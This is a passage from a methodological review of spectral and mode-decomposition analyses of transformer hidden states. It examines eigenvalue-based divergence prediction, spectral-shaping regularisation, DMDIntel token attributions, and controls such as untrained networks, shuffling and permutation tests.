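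The interval also treats the 214 runs as independent, but all the failures came from one of the six normalisation settings, the one without normalisation. That setting also has the highest average near-unit share, which would happen one time in six if the settings were ranked at random. A low spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue modulus) would also identify the failing group, since it averages 1.11 without normalisation and between 2.23 and 7.48 with it. These averages are hard to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 0.845 for the spectral radius. The spectral-radius column may be mislabelled, since the paper's text gives 1.11 as an eigenvector condition number.

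Every DeepNorm eigenvalue in the table had a modulus above 1.05, yet no DeepNorm run diverged. Kim and colleagues attribute this to DeepNorm's scaling and note that, more generally, eigenvalues outside the unit circle do not correspond directly to failure.

We also cannot treat the score as a probability. Kim and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.283, so predicted probabilities and observed failure rates differ by 28 percentage points on average. The group averages in the table give a similar error of about 0.31. Two thirds of that comes from Post-LN, which has a score of 0.66 but no failures.

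The score also cannot account for learning rate, because it comes from a forward pass before training. Two runs with the same starting weights have the same score even if their learning rates differ. Yet without normalisation, the highest learning rate that kept divergence below 20 per cent was 0.002, and two thirds of the runs between 0.005 and 0.01 diverged.

A better test compares networks that don't differ in such an obvious way. Kim and colleagues provide a small one with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of several feed-forward networks. Four configurations had near-unit shares of 0.45, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72, and 1, 2, 4 and 6 of their 24 runs diverged. Divergence rose with the near-unit share, as predicted, but so did the spectral radius and the error of the linear fit, so we can't tell from four configurations which of the three matters.

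### What spectral regularisation adds

Kim and colleagues also changed the spectrum during training, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on comparing normalised and unnormalised networks. Their method, Koopman spectral shaping, adds a two-part penalty to the training loss. One part discourages eigenvalues with modulus above 1.05, and the other pushes the near-unit share towards a target between 0.3 and 0.5. They compared it with generic regularisers that use similar compute, on networks without normalisation, with 24 runs for each method.

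| Method | Runs that diverged | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 16 of 24 | 66.7% |
| Random penalty on residual-stream size | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Penalty on activation variance | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |
| Near-unit target only | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Penalty on large eigenvalues only | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |
| Full spectral shaping | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |

The fall from 16 failures to 3 is too large to attribute to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 even when the comparison is with the Jacobian penalty, the best of the generic methods. This supports the claim that changing the fitted eigenvalues can make training more stable.

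The evidence for the near-unit share is weaker. The near-unit target alone had 10 failures, almost the same as the Jacobian penalty's 11. Full spectral shaping had 3 failures and the penalty on large eigenvalues alone had 8, but the p-value for that difference is about 0.17. More runs could show whether both parts are necessary.

Regularisation strength could also explain the result. The full method's 12.5 per cent divergence rate was measured with a penalty weight of 0.15. With a weight of 0.10, 6 of 24 runs diverged, which is not clearly better than the Jacobian penalty (p about 0.23). The comparison gave the methods equal compute, but a penalty can take a lot of compute and still have little effect on the model's weights. A fairer test would tune every regulariser on one set of runs and compare them on another.

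Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.87 between the change in near-unit share and the reduction in divergence. But stable training may itself change the spectrum. LAMB, an optimiser with no spectral penalty, lowered the average near-unit share from 0.85 to 0.75 and divergence from 66.7 to 45.8 per cent. To separate cause from effect, one could change the near-unit share while holding the size of the layers' updates constant, then see whether the failure rate changes.

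### DMDIntel and another model's rankings

DMDIntel ranks words by how far they move a vector along modes fitted from token to token. Joshi and colleagues use the output of the feed-forward network at one layer, subtract the vector that an empty prompt produces there, and keep five modes.

They fine-tuned three language models to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news, and used 1,000 test sentences from each dataset. The reference was a ranking by GPT-4.1 of up to 20 words by their importance to the correct label. They compared DMDIntel with three baselines:

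- principal components, with the same scoring of tokens
- integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token as the input changes from blank to real
- SHAP, which estimates each token's average contribution when it joins different sets of other tokens

The table gives the percentage of reference words that each method recovered, averaged over the three models. Each method could select 20 tokens for reviews and 10 for the other tasks.

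| Task | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Principal components | DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 48% | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| Positive reviews | 50% | 63% | 72% | 76% |
| Hateful posts | 53% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Fake news | 51% | 60% | 70% | 75% |

DMDIntel has the highest average on every task. It beats SHAP by 11 to 25 percentage points, but principal components by only about 2 to 5. The smaller lead is the relevant one for a claim about dynamics, because the principal component directions are computed without using the order of the tokens.

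DMDIntel's small lead over principal components depends on how many modes are kept. With seven instead of five, principal components recovered as many reference words as DMDIntel, or slightly more, on negative reviews and nearly as many on positive ones. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the additional DMD modes are noisy.

They also tried four versions of DMDIntel and reported the best for each setting, whereas principal components had only one version. Picking the best of four probably explains little of the lead. If the four versions were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be too high by about one standard error on average. With 1,000 sentences and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in recall, one standard error is less than 1 point.

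All the scores would be easier to interpret if they were compared with those of a random ranking. In a sentence with 30 candidate words, 20 words drawn at random recover two thirds of any reference list on average. If sentence lengths were spread evenly within the ranges that Joshi and colleagues used and every token was a candidate, random selection would recover about 46 per cent of the reference words for reviews and 29 per cent for the other tasks. SHAP's scores on reviews are barely higher than 46 per cent. If stop words such as "the" were not candidates, random selection would recover even more of the reference words.

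The GPT-4.1 reference agrees fairly well with human judgement. On a measure of rank overlap from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.61 to 0.72 between two annotators and 0.54 to 0.70 between GPT-4.1 and the annotators. A method with high recall therefore finds words that people consider relevant to the label.

Matching GPT-4.1's reference list doesn't show that the classifier used those words, since GPT-4.1 ranked them without examining the classifier. If a classifier had learned to label every review containing "returning" as negative, a method that correctly identified this shortcut would rank "returning" first and miss most of the reference list. A method that picked out emotional words would score well but be wrong about the classifier.

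Joshi and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's decisions depend on the highest-ranked tokens, by replacing those tokens with spaces and measuring the loss of accuracy. Across nine combinations of model and class, the average loss was 29.7 percentage points when principal components ranked the tokens, 26.9 with DMDIntel and 26.7 with integrated gradients. The loss was larger with principal components than with DMDIntel in seven of the nine. On accuracy, DMDIntel came last of the three methods in four cases, although the main text describes it as consistently first or second. In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues claim only that DMDIntel covers the words relevant to a label, not that it finds the words a decision depends on.

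They also report errors of 6 to 13 per cent in reconstructing the hidden states from the modes, and take this as evidence that a linear approximation is accurate. But each fit uses one sentence of at most 100 tokens, and the hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so DMD could reconstruct even random vectors well.

### Static, shuffled and mismatched data

The most direct control for a topic fingerprint is a static subspace, made from the K largest principal directions of each subject's hidden states. It uses the same states as the modes but does not pair layers. The value of K, the distance measure and the split into halves should match those used for the modes. The analyst should also repeat the test with each subject's mean state. If either baseline scores as well as the modes, the position of the states is enough to explain the result. The comparison should count the subjects on which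 the methods disagree, because 72 per cent is only 41 of 57 subjects, and a gap of two or three subjects could easily be chance.

Shuffling the layer order tests whether the sequence matters. The analyst applies one random layer order to every prompt, pairs each state with the next in that order, and refits the operator. If the fingerprints work just as well, they do not depend on the order in which the network applies its layers. Moving the columns of X and Y together leaves the operator unchanged, so it cannot serve as this control. Random orders create larger steps between states, so the prediction error will usually rise even if order is irrelevant to the claim. Reversing the order avoids this problem because neighbouring layers stay together.

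Mismatched pairs test whether the result depends on how individual states change. The analyst gives each input the successor of a different prompt from the same subject and the same layer. DMD uses the pairing only through the average of yxᵀ. After the mismatch, this average is approximately

Σ ȳ_l x̄_lᵀ / L,

where x̄_l and ȳ_l are the mean input and successor at transition l, and L is the number of transitions. For Qwen2.5-3B, this matrix has a rank of at most 36 and contains only the subject's average path through the layers. If the fingerprints still identify subjects, that path is enough. After centring each layer separately, even the average path disappears, and any structure that remains is sampling noise.

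A shared-rule control tests the claim that a network processes topics differently. The analyst fits one operator to all topics together, replaces every real successor with that operator's prediction, and then computes a separate fingerprint for each topic as before. Every topic follows the same rule by construction. If the fingerprints' nearest neighbours still match categories 72 per cent of the time, a match rate that high doesn't show that the rules differ.

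For DMDIntel, the corresponding control shuffles the tokens before fitting the modes but keeps the real token-to-token changes for scoring. A simpler control drops the modes and ranks tokens by the length of the change each one causes. If this control recovers as many reference words as DMDIntel, the modes do not improve the ranking.

### Untrained networks and random walks

Running the whole analysis on an untrained network tests whether a result requires training. Chance is often the wrong comparison, because even random layers preserve much of the information in their input.

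*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features that are each rarely active. It scored how closely written descriptions of the features matched the text that activated them. Trained and randomised Pythia models had similar scores, while a control that replaced the token embeddings with random vectors scored near chance. The embeddings or properties of the text may therefore account for much of the score in both kinds of model.

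The untrained-network control can also support a result. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in individual coordinates of the hidden state. With a threshold of 0.75, untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B had none of the 175 features, and an untrained Mistral 7B had 11. Average scores were between 0.60 and 0.68 in the three untrained networks and between 0.76 and 0.84 after training. The baseline was therefore well above 0.5, the usual chance level for this kind of score. The control used one random seed, and using several would show how much the untrained scores vary.

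Fernando and Guitchounts obtained both outcomes in one study. They grouped the residual stream's coordinates by how strongly their activity was correlated, then tested whether these groups explained more of the Jacobian's variance than random groups of the same sizes. The correlated groups explained more at all 32 layers of untrained OLMo, and the effect was larger there than in any trained network they tested. The result described earlier, about coordinates linked to several groups, appeared only with training and was already significant at 14 layers partway through training. They recommend reporting an untrained baseline whenever possible.

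The choice of untrained network matters in spectral work because standard starting weights can produce small updates, so a difference after training might reflect only larger updates. Shuffling the trained entries within each weight matrix keeps the size of the weights but destroys most of their learned arrangement. Re-randomising one layer at a time can identify the layers a result comes from. Repeating the analysis on partly trained checkpoints can show when in training the result appears.

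*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states as a control that takes little compute. This is useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, but applying the same rotation to all layers leaves the eigenvalues and the angles between fingerprints unchanged, so a spectral result will always pass this control.

Random walks built from a network's own starting states and updates, as in the earlier null model, are a control to use alongside untrained networks. For topic fingerprints, the analyst should draw the random updates from a pool covering all topics. If the fingerprints still identify topics, the starting states contain enough information to identify them.

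### Simple predictors and many tests

When a spectral score predicts an outcome, the analyst should measure how much it improves a prediction based on facts available without it, such as normalisation, learning rate, depth and average update size. For a yes-or-no fact such as normalisation, the analyst can calculate the score's AUROC separately within each group. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, this is possible only for runs without normalisation, because the other groups had no failures. A better experiment would choose learning rates at which roughly half the runs fail under every normalisation method and test the score on settings not used to develop it.

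Analysing spectra layer by layer also makes it easy to run many tests. An analyst who tests 32 eigenvalues at each of 32 layers runs 1,024 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05, about 51 will appear significant even if no relationship is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem on a small scale with a randomly initialised BERT model and 300 film reviews. Several principal components at various layers were correlated with whether the reviews were positive, although the network was untrained. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, but it does not address the paper's other finding, that a simple classifier trained on the random network's states can still predict sentiment.

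The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.00005 here. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Fernando and Guitchounts used across layers, is less strict. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its position divided by m. That result and all those before it count as significant. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5 per cent of the significant results are false positives.

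A permutation test can deal with correlated modes and layers more directly. The analyst breaks the claimed relationship, for example by shuffling topic labels, repeats the entire analysis, and records the largest effect anywhere in the network. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of repetitions with an effect at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Twenty repetitions are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is 1/21. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 separate permutation tests, each test would need at least 20,479 repetitions. The test accounts for choices such as rank, layer and number of modes only if the analyst makes those choices again in every repetition. Otherwise, the analyst should make them on separate data.

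A small p-value from a permutation test is evidence against only the null hypothesis that the permutation simulates. Kayal and Dashti found a correlation of only 0.20 between fingerprint distances and distances between subject names. Shuffling the subject labels 5,000 times gave p = 0.0002, the smallest value possible with that many shuffles. The test shows that fingerprints are related to subject matter, but a static subspace could also pass it. A test for dynamics would have to keep each subject's hidden states and change only their order.
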